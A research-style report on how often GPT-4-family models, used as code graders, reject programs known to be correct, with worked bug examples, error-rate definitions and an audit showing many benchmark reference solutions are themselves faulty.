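# Can GPT-4 recognise correct solutions to programming exercises? Testing language-model graders on known-good code

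## What does it mean to test a grader on code known to be correct?

A language model can mark a programming exercise by reading the task and a program, then judging whether the program solves the task. Teachers can use this on homework, and software companies can use it in code review, where new code is checked before a team adopts it. This report calls a model in this role a grader, though many papers call it a "judge" or "reviewer". A grader can pass an incorrect program or fail a correct one. To measure how often it fails correct programs, researchers give it programs known to be correct and count the rejections.

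Azaiz, Kiesler and Strickroth (2024), in *Feedback-Generation for Programming Exercises With GPT-4*, collected feedback from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on 55 homework submissions from a first-year Java course at LMU Munich. One exercise asked for a program that uses a "while" loop to print all the odd numbers from 1 to 10, and then prints "Boom!". One student's program started its counter at 0. This is a reconstruction of what its core might have looked like:

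```java
int i = 0;
while (i <= 10) {
    if (i % 2 == 1) {
        System.out.println(i);
    }
    i = i + 1;
}
System.out.println("Boom!");
```

The loop repeats for as long as its counter, `i`, is 10 or less. Each pass prints `i` if it is odd, meaning that dividing it by 2 leaves a remainder of 1, and then adds 1 to `i`. The first pass prints nothing because `i` starts at 0. The program then prints 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, followed by "Boom!". Starting at 1 would produce the same output with one fewer pass.

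In its feedback, GPT-4 Turbo listed the 0 as a "Logical error" and told the student to begin at 1, but added that starting at 0 "would still produce the same correct sequence". This was partly due to the prompt, which asked the model to find all kinds of errors and never asked for a pass or a fail. The researchers often could not tell whether the model had classed a submission as correct, so a proper test needs a question with a yes-or-no answer.

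*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) describes a justified rejection by Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. The program was supposed to find the largest number that divides two others, by repeatedly replacing the pair until it reached the answer. Given 35 and 21, it moved to 14 and 21, then repeated that pair forever. Haiku's explanation traced exactly those steps, and its repaired version returned 7, the right answer. A reader can check this by hand. The loop that starts at 0 has no such failure to check, because the program takes no input and prints the right output.

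### What a grader receives, and how tests differ

The grader receives one program and the requirement, a written description of the task that often includes a few worked examples of inputs and outputs. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) told the model to act as a senior software engineer and answer YES or NO to whether the code satisfies the requirement. Longer versions of their prompt also asked for reasons, either alone or with a corrected program. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) asked in one of their prompts for a 0 or a 1 with a rationale. They withheld any reference solution because a real code reviewer would not have one.

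Tests work by running the program. Gu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, give a very small exercise that shows how: take a list of distinct strings and check whether any two have the same length. Written as tests in the language Python, the exercise's two examples become:

```python
assert same_length(["aa", "b", "ccc", "dd"]) == True
assert same_length(["a", "bb", "ccc"]) == False
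```

Each line is an assertion, a condition that stops the run with an error if it is false. A test suite is the full set of assertions for one task. One of the incorrect programs in Gu and colleagues' paper compares each string with itself, so it returns True for any non-empty list. It passes the first assertion but fails the second, so it would have passed a suite containing only the first.

Tests check a program only on the inputs somebody thought to try. In the basic version of the task, the grader runs nothing and has to work out from the code what the program would do on every input the requirement allows. In principle it can catch a bug that the tests miss, but it can also report a failure that would never happen.

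Most of the programs in these experiments come from benchmarks, public collections of tasks for comparing models. A benchmark task normally comes with a reference solution, a program that the benchmark's makers supply as one correct answer among many possible ones. Some papers write "canonical solution" or "target function". Reference solutions are the usual source of known-good code, and submissions that passed their tests are the other. Five benchmarks matter most:

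- HumanEval has 164 hand-written Python tasks. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024) gives averages of 7.7 unit tests (small automatic checks) and 2.7 worked examples per task.
- MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, consists of Python tasks described in plain language, with reference solutions. In the version that Jin and Chen released, each task has three assertions.
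- QuixBugs is much smaller, with 40 algorithms. Each comes as a defective program and a corrected one.
- HumanEvalPack builds on HumanEval. It adds a deliberately broken version of each solution, with a label for the kind of bug, and it includes translations into other languages such as Java.
- CoderEval has 230 Java and 230 Python problems, each with a description, a target function and a test suite. Most of its functions depend on outside code that the grader cannot see: Crupi and colleagues counted only 80 in Java and 58 in Python that do not.

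"Known-good" is always relative to whatever supplied the label, and a few of these reference solutions turn out to be wrong.

### Four outcomes, and two meanings of "false positive"

A program is correct or wrong, and the grader accepts or rejects it, which gives four cases.

| | Grader answers "correct" | Grader answers "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Program is correct | correct acceptance | false rejection |
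| Program is wrong | false acceptance | correct rejection |

The false-rejection rate is the number of correct programs that the grader rejects, divided by the number of correct programs it judges. If a grader rejects 41 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions, its false-rejection rate is 25% and its acceptance rate is 75%. The false-acceptance rate is the number of wrong programs that the grader accepts, divided by the number of wrong programs it judges. Adding more buggy programs to the test doesn't change the false-rejection rate, because that rate counts only correct programs. It can change overall accuracy, which depends on how many programs of each kind the experimenter included.

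Many papers instead use the terms "false positive" and "false negative", whose meanings depend on which class is positive. Jin and Chen treat correct code as the positive class, so a false positive is a buggy program that the grader accepted, and a false negative is a correct program that it rejected. Crupi and colleagues use the terms the same way.

Bug-finding research usually uses the opposite convention, in which a positive is a bug found. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) asks models whether a stated property of a program holds, and counts a false positive when the model answers ERROR although the property holds. Mahmud (2026) also treats "buggy" as the positive class in *RTLReviewBench*, which tests models as reviewers of hardware designs.

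A reader who misses the switch can get a result backwards. The paper on execution traces reports 1,069 false negatives and 148 false positives from one run of 14 models. Its false negatives are violations that the models overlooked, so the models passed bad code about seven times as often as they rejected good code. Under Jin and Chen's definitions, the same counts would mean the reverse. Mahmud and Farrag's terms, false rejection and false acceptance, keep their meaning whichever class is positive, so it is safest to translate every paper's figures into them before comparing results.

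### Why known-good code is half a test

If every program tested is correct, every "wrong" verdict from the grader is a false rejection. False acceptance cannot occur, so the test isolates the error of interest. The benchmark also includes reference solutions, so nobody has to write buggy programs or argue about whether a planted bug resembles a real one.

In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) showed three models more than 700 correct programs. They reported a single score, the "requirement-conformance recognition rate", which is another name for the acceptance rate.

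A low score on such a test shows that the grader is poor at recognising correct code, provided the labels are right. A high score is harder to interpret, because a program that always prints "correct" would score 100%. One that always prints "wrong" would score zero, even though it would flag every program in a set of buggy ones.

Real models have come close to accepting everything and to rejecting everything. DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, a small open model in the study by Crupi and colleagues, accepted 82% of the Java methods that passed their tests and 79% of those that failed. When Jin and Chen asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, for a verdict with reasons on MBPP programs, it accepted 0.38% of the buggy programs and rejected 91.9% of the correct ones.

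Subtracting the percentage of wrong programs accepted from the percentage of correct programs accepted puts the two models on a common scale. A perfect grader gets 100 points, and a grader that always gives the same answer gets 0. DeepSeek Coder gets 3 points and Llama just under 8. One looks lenient and the other vigilant, but both models' verdicts give very little information about the program. Mahmud makes a similar point about strict graders, which can flag nearly every bug simply by failing nearly everything, even when their objections have little to do with the real defects.

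Earlier models often leaned towards "yes". Gu and colleagues built sets of programs written by language models, half of them correct and half subtly wrong. CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and did much better on the correct programs than on the wrong ones. A test on known-good code alone would have overstated the accuracy of all three. GPT-4 was right about 80% of the time and did not lean towards "yes".

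The remedy is a paired design, in which each task supplies one correct and one buggy program and the grader sees them separately. Jin and Chen switched to this design in their 2026 study of over 1,400 programs so that they could calculate both error rates on the same requirements. Mahmud also reports a stricter score that counts a pair only if the grader judges both programs correctly. A grader that always gives the same answer scores zero, and one that flips a coin scores about 25%. The correct programs still measure whether GPT-4 recognises correct solutions, while the buggy ones show whether a high score came from accepting everything.

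### Which models "GPT-4" covers

These studies cover four OpenAI models with "GPT-4" in their names. Gu and colleagues tested GPT-4. Azaiz and colleagues and Crupi and colleagues both used GPT-4 Turbo. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o in both of their studies, and Mahmud included GPT-4.1.

All four are now old. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on 13 February but keep them for the time being in the API, which lets other software call the models. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reports that OpenAI switched off older versions of GPT-4 in the API on 23 October. OpenAI had already switched off the exact version of GPT-4 Turbo that flagged the loop starting at 0 on 26 March, according to a reply in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on its developer forum. Nobody can now repeat that experiment through the API with the same model. When Farrag replicated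 Jin and Chen's study in November 2026, the OpenAI model among the six main graders was GPT-6 Luna.

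## How often did GPT-4 models accept correct solutions?

In studies published between 2024 and 2026 that asked GPT-4 models mainly for a verdict, the models accepted between 46% and 87% of correct programs. The figure depended on who wrote the programs and how the prompt phrased the question.

### GPT-4 Turbo on CoderEval

Crupi and colleagues first checked whether CoderEval's tests were reliable. They dropped 59 of the 460 problems because the reference solution failed its own tests, and another 27 because a dummy program could pass, such as one that had an empty body or only returned 0. That left 184 problems in Java and 190 in Python.

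Eight language models, including GPT-4 Turbo, wrote solutions to the CoderEval problems. All eight then judged these solutions and the human-written references, a total of 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions. Test results determined which solutions counted as correct. GPT-4 Turbo did best overall with a two-step prompt that had it reason step by step about the program and then answer "Yes" or "No".

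With that prompt, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 72% of the correct Java methods and 50% of the wrong ones. In Python it accepted 46% of the correct functions and 35% of the wrong ones. It was therefore more likely to accept wrong code than to reject correct code in Java, while the opposite was true in Python.

Crupi and colleagues summarised the match between verdicts and tests with Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

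kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose GPT-4 Turbo judges 100 Java methods, half of them correct. At the rates above, it accepts 36 of the 50 correct methods and rejects 25 of the 50 wrong ones, so it agrees with the tests 61 times. A grader that gave the same number of "Yes" answers at random would agree about 50 times. Kappa is then (0.61 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.22. On the study's actual mix of programs, kappa was 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. A perfect grader would score 1, and Crupi and colleagues treat anything below 0.10 as no agreement. GPT-4 Turbo's kappa varied little across the four prompts they tried, from 0.15 to 0.21 in Java and from 0.05 to 0.11 in Python.

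The 72% covers correct Java methods from every source. For the human-written references alone, GPT-4 Turbo accepted about 53%. This rate has to be calculated from a "bias coefficient", which is the share of programs that the grader accepts minus the share that pass their tests. GPT-4 Turbo's coefficient on these references was −0.47. All of them pass their tests, because Crupi and colleagues had removed the ones that didn't, so the share accepted is 1 − 0.47.

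All eight graders had negative coefficients on human-written Java code, from −0.22 for CodeLlama 7B to −0.72 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 Turbo's coefficients on model-written code were all positive, from 0.19 to 0.41, and highest for its own code. Crupi and colleagues conclude that language models systematically underrate human code, perhaps because it is less natural to them than model-written code.

Part of this contrast comes from the measure itself. A grader can't overrate programs that are all correct, so the coefficient for the references could only be zero or negative. Comparing acceptance rates on correct programs alone is fairer, but a gap remains. If GPT-4 Turbo accepted 72% of all the correct Java methods but only 53% of the human-written ones, it must have accepted more than 72% of the correct model-written ones. This gap may exist because the human-written group contains more hard problems,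 since every problem has a human-written reference but only those that some model solved have a correct model-written program.

The outside code that many CoderEval functions depend on doesn't seem to explain the results. When Crupi and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 138 functions without such dependencies, their findings didn't change.

To test how stable the acceptances were, the researchers took 332 correct programs that both GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 had accepted and rewrote each without changing what it does, for example by turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop or renaming a variable. GPT-4 Turbo accepted only 79% of the rewritten Java programs and 64% of the rewritten Python programs. Some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between runs, since the comparison didn't include a second verdict on the unchanged programs. Even so, a teacher using this grader could expect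 it to fail some students for writing a correct loop in a different style.

### GPT-4o on benchmark reference solutions

Jin and Chen tested GPT-4o in 2025 on reference solutions from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Their shortest prompt, called Direct, asked only for a yes or no. With this prompt, GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the solutions from HumanEval, 63.7% from MBPP and 62.5% from QuixBugs.

Jin and Chen released a paired dataset with their 2026 paper, containing 164 HumanEval pairs, 533 MBPP pairs and 40 QuixBugs pairs. The planted HumanEval bugs came from HumanEvalPack, and the defective QuixBugs programs came from QuixBugs itself. MBPP has no buggy versions, so Jin and Chen took the buggy openings of programs from another collection and completed each with the rest of the reference solution.

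The table gives the false-rejection rates from both papers with the Direct prompt. The 2025 figures are 100% minus the published acceptance rates.

| Grader | HumanEval, 2025 | HumanEval, 2026 | MBPP, 2025 | MBPP, 2026 | QuixBugs, 2025 | QuixBugs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.6% | 26.2% | 36.3% | 35.9% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.9% | 25.6% | 33.5% | 34.7% | 27.5% | 25.0% |
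| Claude Sonnet (3.5 in 2025, 4.5 in 2026) | 22.0% | 26.2% | 43.1% | 58.5% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o rejected 78 of the 164 HumanEval reference solutions in the 2025 paper but only 43 in the 2026 paper. Its results on MBPP and QuixBugs changed little. Similarly, the rejection rate for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell by 15 points on HumanEval and changed by less than three points elsewhere.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Cihan, İçöz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, ran each of their experiments with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash three times, and the standard deviation of the accuracy never exceeded 1.61 points. A change in GPT-4o itself would probably have affected the MBPP results as well, and it wouldn't explain Gemini's fall. The difference therefore seems to come from the HumanEval material. The 2025 paper used HumanEval's own descriptions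 and solutions, while the 2026 paper took them from HumanEvalPack and used its function declarations to assemble complete programs. A difference in how the task or the code was presented to the grader could have caused the shift, but this is a guess. The published figures for the share of HumanEval's correct solutions that GPT-4o rejects are therefore a quarter and a half.

The Claude row compares two different models. The newer one, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, rejected more correct programs than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on all three benchmarks, and twice as many on QuixBugs. QuixBugs has only 40 programs, so each verdict moves the rate by 2.5 points, but a 20-point change still means eight more rejections.

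GPT-4o wrongly accepted fewer of the buggy programs in the 2026 dataset than Gemini did (2.4% versus 8.5% on HumanEval, 3.7% versus 10.3% on MBPP, and about 11% versus 22.5% on QuixBugs). Gemini also accepted more of the correct programs, slightly more on HumanEval and MBPP and ten points more on QuixBugs, so a test on known-good code alone would have ranked it first on all three. When the share of buggy programs accepted is subtracted from the share of correct programs accepted, GPT-4o scores higher than Gemini on each benchmark.

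Cihan and colleagues found a larger reversal. They gave the same two models HumanEval's 164 reference solutions with a prompt that also asked for a corrected program where needed. GPT-4o accepted 42.1% and Gemini 66.7%. They then tested the models on 492 programs that older AI coding tools had written for the same tasks, 234 of them correct. GPT-4o judged 68.5% of these programs correctly and Gemini 63.9%. GPT-4o tended to reject correct programs, and Gemini tended to accept wrong ones. Cihan and colleagues prefer GPT-4o's kind of error for code review because a false rejection mostly inconveniences the author, while a false acceptance puts a bug into the product. That preference may not suit grading, where a false rejection means a student loses marks for a correct answer.

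The false-rejection rates on these benchmarks are somewhat too high because some of the reference solutions are wrong. Farrag found that 17 of the HumanEval solutions and 8 of the MBPP solutions fail stronger tests. The 533 MBPP pairs also cover only 91 tasks, so a single disputed solution can count several times. But label errors can't explain most of the gap between these older models and current ones, because both were tested on the same programs with the same labels and scoring. Jin and Chen's five models rejected an average of 41.9% of the supposedly correct programs with the Direct prompt, while Farrag's six models from November 2026 rejected 14.9%.

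### GPT-4 and GPT-4o on programs written by other models

Gu and colleagues built their half-correct, half-wrong sets by sampling many programs for each problem from smaller models. They kept five correct programs per problem and five "counterfeits", which are wrong programs that pass some weak check. For HumanEval, a counterfeit had to pass at least 10% of an enlarged set of tests. They discarded problems that didn't yield enough of both kinds. Besides HumanEval, they used LeetCode, a collection of practice problems for job interviews, and ODEX, whose tasks use a wide range of Python libraries.

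To count as correct on HumanEval, a program had to pass all the original tests and at least 95% of the enlarged set. Gu and colleagues allowed this margin because good programs sometimes failed tests in the enlarged set over tiny differences in numerical precision. ODEX descriptions can be vague, so for that benchmark they also showed the grader the assertions that decide the label, which makes the task somewhat easier.

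GPT-4 accepted 299 of the 345 correct HumanEval programs (87%), the highest rate in any of these studies. It accepted 151 of 230 on LeetCode (66%) and 183 of 260 on ODEX (70%). It also accepted 19% of the counterfeits on HumanEval, 16% on LeetCode and 12% on ODEX. It rejected correct programs more than twice as often as it accepted counterfeits on LeetCode and ODEX, but slightly less often on HumanEval.

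GPT-3.5, which leaned towards "yes", accepted 221 of the 230 correct LeetCode programs but also 211 of the 230 counterfeits.

GPT-4 sometimes accepted an incorrect program even after noticing the bug. In one case, a program was supposed to count consonants but ignored capital letters. GPT-4 pointed this out, then assumed that the input would contain only lowercase letters and accepted the program. But an example in the requirement contained capitals, so the program failed it.

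Correct programs were much rarer in the benchmark from *CodeJudge-Eval* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2024), where only 178 of the final 1,860 programs were correct. Sixteen language models wrote the programs to solve problems from APPS, a collection drawn from programming contests and interview sites. In the easiest version of the test, the grader chose between "accepted", "does not compile" and "has errors".

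GPT-4o chose correctly 84.3% of the time, only about three points better than the 81.2% it would have scored by always answering "has errors". Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend macro F1, a score that gives each of the three answers equal weight however rare it is. GPT-4o scored 38.2 out of 100, compared with 29.9 for always answering "has errors" and 50.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither measure shows how many of the 178 correct programs GPT-4o accepted, so the result is weak evidence of how often it rejects correct code.

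Zhao and colleagues found that models that can solve a task don't always judge solutions to it well. GPT-4o could write a correct solution for 120 of the tasks, but it judged other models' solutions accurately on only 31 of those. In one example, the task is to find the number, no larger than a given one, whose digits have the highest sum. One model solved this task but then accepted a wrong program for it. The program gives the right answers for the two examples in the requirement, 100 and 521. But given 499, it lowers the first digit and returns 399, whose digits have a lower sum than those of 499.

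### Why the studies disagree

The next table lists the studies that report both rates for a GPT-4 model. The last column is the first rate minus the second.

| Study and grader | Programs | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, GPT-4 | HumanEval, model-written | 86.7% | 18.6% | 68.1 |
| | LeetCode, model-written | 65.7% | 15.7% | 50.0 |
| | ODEX, model-written | 70.4% | 12.3% | 58.1 |
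| Crupi and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | CoderEval Java, mixed authors | 72% | 50% | 22 |
| | CoderEval Python, mixed authors | 46% | 35% | 11 |
| Jin and Chen (2026), GPT-4o | HumanEval, references and planted bugs | 73.8% | 2.4% | 71.4 |
| | MBPP, references and planted bugs | 64.1% | 3.7% | 60.4 |
| | QuixBugs, corrected and defective versions | 65.0% | 10.9% | 54.1 |

GPT-4o was a strict grader in Jin and Chen's study and rejected many correct programs, but it separated correct from buggy programs about as well as GPT-4 did in Gu and colleagues' study. GPT-4 Turbo accepted a similar share of the correct Java methods on CoderEval, but it was much worse at telling correct methods from incorrect ones.

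The rate of false acceptance depended heavily on where the wrong programs came from. It was lowest for planted bugs and highest for wrong programs that models had written for CoderEval. When Crupi and colleagues planted a bug in each of the 332 accepted programs, GPT-4 Turbo judged at least 88% of the altered versions to be wrong, but it had missed half of the naturally occurring failures in Java. Planted bugs seem to be easier to spot, so the low false-acceptance rates in Jin and Chen's study probably understate how often GPT-4o would accept naturally occurring wrong programs. The MBPP rates may understate this further, since Farrag found that more than half of the distinct buggy programs there don't compile.

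Acceptance also seems to depend on who wrote the correct program. On HumanEval tasks, GPT-4 accepted 87% of the correct programs by CodeLlama 7B, while GPT-4o accepted between 52% and 74% of the human-written references. That comparison mixes two graders and two prompts. The CoderEval result is better evidence because the grader and prompt stayed the same and the human-written programs were still accepted less often.

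Two findings weaken the case that differences in problem difficulty explain both results. Gu and colleagues excluded the hardest problems by keeping only those that a smaller model had solved at least five times, but they found almost no relation between how easily a model could solve a problem and how accurately it judged programs for it. In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4o's macro F1 was higher on competition problems (47.5) than on introductory ones (38.9). However, neither study measured acceptance of correct programs separately by difficulty.

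The prompts also differed. For HumanEval, Gu and colleagues showed GPT-4 two solved examples, one correct and one wrong, and had it reason before answering. Jin and Chen's Direct prompt allowed only a yes or a no. Cihan and colleagues told GPT-4o to consider edge cases and correct any wrong code, and it accepted only 42% of the same HumanEval reference solutions. With Jin and Chen's longer prompts, GPT-4o accepted an even smaller share.

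## Were the "known-good" solutions really correct?

One of HumanEval's faulty reference solutions is supposed to check whether a date is valid. It rejects any date that meets this condition:

```python
month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30
```

This check was evidently meant to rule out the 31st in 30-day months. But Python groups "and" before "or", so the function rejects the 31st of every month, including valid dates such as 31 December 1999. A grader that rejects this program is right, but the study will count its answer as a false rejection.

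Liu, Xia and colleagues, in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), found this error, which HumanEval's own tests don't catch. They wrote a new solution to each of the 164 tasks, ran it and the original on the same inputs, and compared the results. They found 18 defective reference solutions, or 11%. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow on inputs of reasonable size.

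Liu and colleagues also built a stronger test set, HumanEval+. ChatGPT wrote about 30 inputs per task, and their tool, EvalPlus, altered these to make up to 1,000 more. For 83 tasks, they wrote conditions that an input must meet, such as being greater than 0, so that a program wouldn't fail for mishandling inputs the requirement rules out. HumanEval+ has 764 tests per task on average, compared with 9.6 in the original by their count.

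Weak tests also mislabel submissions, the other source of known-good code. Liu and colleagues give an example that ChatGPT wrote for a task asking for the sorted, unique elements that two lists share. Shortened, the program amounts to this:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

ChatGPT's program sorts the elements shared by two lists but then puts them into a set, which doesn't keep them in order. It passed HumanEval's tests, but when both lists were 6, 8, 1 it returned 8, 1, 6. GPT-4's own solutions passed the original tests on 145 tasks (88.4%) and a stronger set of tests on 125 (76.2%), so about one in seven of the GPT-4 programs that would count as correct under HumanEval's tests fails the stronger ones.

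Crupi and colleagues dropped 86 CoderEval problems after much simpler checks. These showed, for example, that an empty function passed the tests for nine Java problems. Such checks find only gross faults, and the date function would have passed them because it passes its own tests.

### How wrong labels change the measured rate

Suppose that a share *e* of the programs labelled correct is in fact faulty. The grader rejects a share *r* of the programs that really are correct, which is its true false-rejection rate, and a share *d* of the faulty ones. The rate that the study measures is then:

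observed rejection = (1 − e) × r + e × d

Farrag's six models had an *r* of 3.7% with the Direct prompt under the most thoroughly corrected labels, and they caught 99% of the planted bugs. If 5% of the labels were wrong, 1,000 programs labelled correct would include 50 faulty ones. A grader with these rates would reject about 35 of the 950 correct programs and nearly all of the faulty ones. It would appear to reject 8.5% of correct code, more than twice the true rate, because most of the rejected programs would be faulty ones mislabelled as correct.

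Subtracting *r* from both sides gives the size of the distortion:

observed rejection − r = e × (d − r)

A grader that rejects programs at random has equal *d* and *r*, so wrong labels don't affect its measured rejection rate. They inflate the rate more for graders that are better at separating faulty programs from correct ones. If a second grader also had an *r* of 3.7% but caught only 60% of faulty programs, it would appear to reject 6.5% of correct code. It would look better than the first grader on a test of known-good code, although it misses far more bugs.

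Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare a new test with an established one. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that researchers assume the established test is always right, so they blame every disagreement on the new one. This can make the new test look better or worse than it is, depending on whether the two tests tend to make the same mistakes on the same patients. Similarly, a grader that misreads a task in the same way as whoever wrote the reference solution will accept the faulty program, and the study will count this as correct.

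### Farrag's audit

Jin and Chen acknowledged that their paired design assumes the reference solutions and tests reflect the intent of each task. Farrag tested this assumption while replicating their study with six newer models from six companies: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and the Flash versions of DeepSeek V4.1, Qwen 3.8, MiMo V2.6 and GLM 5.3. Farrag had the models judge Jin and Chen's programs using the original prompts, and added HumanEvalPack's Java translations of the HumanEval programs. Farrag settled the design and analysis before the main run and recorded later changes.

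The audit ran each program on the strongest public tests available, which for HumanEval were the HumanEval+ tests. MBPP has a similar extension, MBPP+, but it had usable tests for only 31 of the 91 MBPP tasks, so the other 60 relied on the three assertions that came with each task. QuixBugs and the Java programs had their own test suites. A program kept its label if it was labelled correct and passed, or labelled buggy and failed.

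Seventeen HumanEval reference solutions failed, along with eight from MBPP and one from QuixBugs. Farrag also removed three MBPP solutions after finding inputs on which they gave wrong answers, and six solutions that the tests couldn't assess. This left 260 of the 295 Python reference solutions. All 164 Java translations passed, bringing the number of programs with an audited "correct" label to 424. Adding 612 buggy programs made an audited set of 1,036.

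A perfect grader would therefore have had a false-rejection rate of at least 10.4% on the original HumanEval labels, from rejecting the 17 faulty solutions. Those solutions could account for a large part of a low false-rejection rate, but a smaller part of GPT-4o's. In Jin and Chen's 2026 study, GPT-4o rejected 43 solutions with the Direct prompt. Even if those included all 17 faulty ones, it also rejected 26 of the other 147, or 18%.

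The 533 MBPP pairs cover only 91 tasks, so each reference solution appeared in an average of about six pairs. The eight faulty solutions appeared in 46 pairs, so a grader that correctly rejected them every time would have been recorded as making 46 false rejections. The repetition made the benchmark look much larger than it was, but it hardly changed the share of faulty labels, which was close to 9% whether counted by task or by pair. The code that Jin and Chen released for checking MBPP programs couldn't reveal any of these faults because it never called the assertions.

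### Wrong labels on buggy programs

Some programs labelled "buggy" were correct, which distorts the false-acceptance rate. Of the 528 distinct buggy programs Jin and Chen assembled for MBPP, 277 didn't compile, mostly because of bad indentation, the spacing Python uses to mark which lines belong together.

Forty of these programs differed from the reference solution only in indentation, and the prompts told graders to ignore indentation errors. For 28 of the 40, the reference solution passed its tests and had no known defect. If a grader followed the instructions and accepted one of these 28, its answer would be counted as a false acceptance.

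Mahmud's hardware benchmark had a similar problem. In 6 of its 120 pairs, Mahmud found that the "buggy" design did the same thing as the correct one and failed only because of how the simulator handled timing. Three of the six had a delay written into the code that made the output arrive too late for the test. The six designs accounted for 59 of the 12 models' 118 apparent misses. The three designs with delays also accounted for all the misses that made most models seem to overlook 30–50% of the bugs from one code generator. Mahmud removed all six pairs from the main results.

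The hardware benchmark also contained a faulty "correct" design, which gave an output of 0 where a table in its specification required 1. All 12 models were right to reject it, but Mahmud left it in, so it accounts for 12 of the 325 false rejections in the main results. Such conflicts were much more common in the raw material, and Mahmud had already discarded 17 of the 89 tasks from one source because the specification and the reference design disagreed.

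### Checking the programs against the requirements

Stronger tests can also be wrong, so Farrag compared disputed programs with the written requirements, a step called adjudication. Of the 29 reference solutions that had failed their tests or a known counterexample, 18 were defective. For another eight, the requirement was unclear about the right answer or the allowed inputs. The tests for the remaining three specified the wrong output, so these solutions went back into the set.

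Farrag found far more errors among the programs that had passed. When Farrag ran the audited reference solutions on new inputs that GPT-6 Luna had generated for another part of the study, 36 solutions failed on an input that the requirement allows. Farrag then examined all 135 audited solutions that at least one grader had rejected when given the Full prompt, which asks for a verdict, reasons and a corrected program, and found 39 more defective solutions. For 29 of those 39, a grader that rejected the program had already named the defect in its explanation.

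Smaller checks found four more, bringing the total to 79 defective programs among the 424 audited programs labelled "correct", or 19%. An evaluation that relied on the strongest public tests would still have mislabelled almost a fifth of its known-good code.

One of these programs came from an MBPP task that asks for the smallest natural number whose factorial is divisible by a given number. The factorial of 6, for example, is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6, or 720. Given 7, the reference solution returned 6, but 720 isn't divisible by 7 and the right answer is 7. This reconstruction makes the same mistake:

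```python
def first_factorial(x):
    fact = 1
    for i in range(1, x):
        fact = fact * i
        if fact % x == 0:
            break
    return i
```

The loop tries every number below `x` and stops if it finds an answer. When `x` is a prime such as 7, no smaller number works, so the function returns the last number it tried, 6. *Find the first natural number whose factorial is divisible by x*, a GeeksforGeeks programming tutorial, has a C++ solution with almost the same loop. In C++, the counter is 7 when the loop ends, so that version returns the right answer. A line-by-line translation into Python would introduce the error, though the MBPP solution may not have been written that way.

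The MBPP task's example contains the mistake too. It gives 4 as the answer for 5, although the factorial of 4 is 24. A grader will reject the program if it uses the description, but might accept it if it uses the example. The reference solution passed the audit because its tests didn't expose the error.

Many of the other defects were specific to Java. Of the 39 programs found by checking rejected code, 28 were Java translations. A standard Java integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and a sum that goes past this limit wraps round to a negative number without raising an error. Python integers have no such limit, so a correct Python solution can become incorrect when translated directly into Java. Remainders also differ. Dividing −3 by 2 leaves a remainder of 1 in Python but −1 in Java, so a Java program that finds odd numbers by looking for a remainder of 1 will miss the negative ones.

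Not everyone would call all 79 programs wrong. In 29 of them, the only defect appeared at a numeric limit. A bank would want to know about such a defect, but a teacher marking a first-year exercise might not take off marks for it.

### From 60.7% to 5.9%

Together, the labels and the choice of models greatly affect the false-rejection rate. The table shows how the rate for the Full prompt changes from the original study to the adjudicated labels.

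| Graders and labels | False-rejection rate | What changed from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 60.7% | |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 20.3% | Models, date, sampling settings, system prompt and means of access |
| Farrag's six models, audited labels | 16.0% | Labels; repeated programs counted once; Java added; stricter reading of verdicts; different averaging |
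| Farrag's six models, adjudicated labels | 5.9% | Defective programs removed and wrongly excluded ones restored |

The biggest drop, from 60.7% to 20.3%, happened with the labels unchanged. Newer models are the obvious explanation, but other conditions changed too. Jin and Chen set the models' temperature to zero, which makes answers less random, while Farrag left it at each provider's default. Farrag also used a different system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the question. Nobody has run the old and new models under identical conditions, so we don't know how much each change contributed.

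Wrong labels can't explain most of the original 60.7% either. If a fifth of Jin and Chen's "correct" programs were faulty and their models rejected all of them, the formula above implies that the models still rejected about 51% of the programs that really were correct.

The drop from 20.3% to 16.0% understates the effect of the audit, because Farrag added the Java programs at the same time and the graders rejected 21.5% of those. The Python results alone are a fairer comparison. When Farrag scored the same answers with the audited labels, the rejection rate fell from 14.3% to 8.8% on HumanEval, from 28.9% to 18.0% on MBPP and from 17.6% to 15.4% on QuixBugs. The average fall was about six points, partly because repeated MBPP programs were no longer counted several times.

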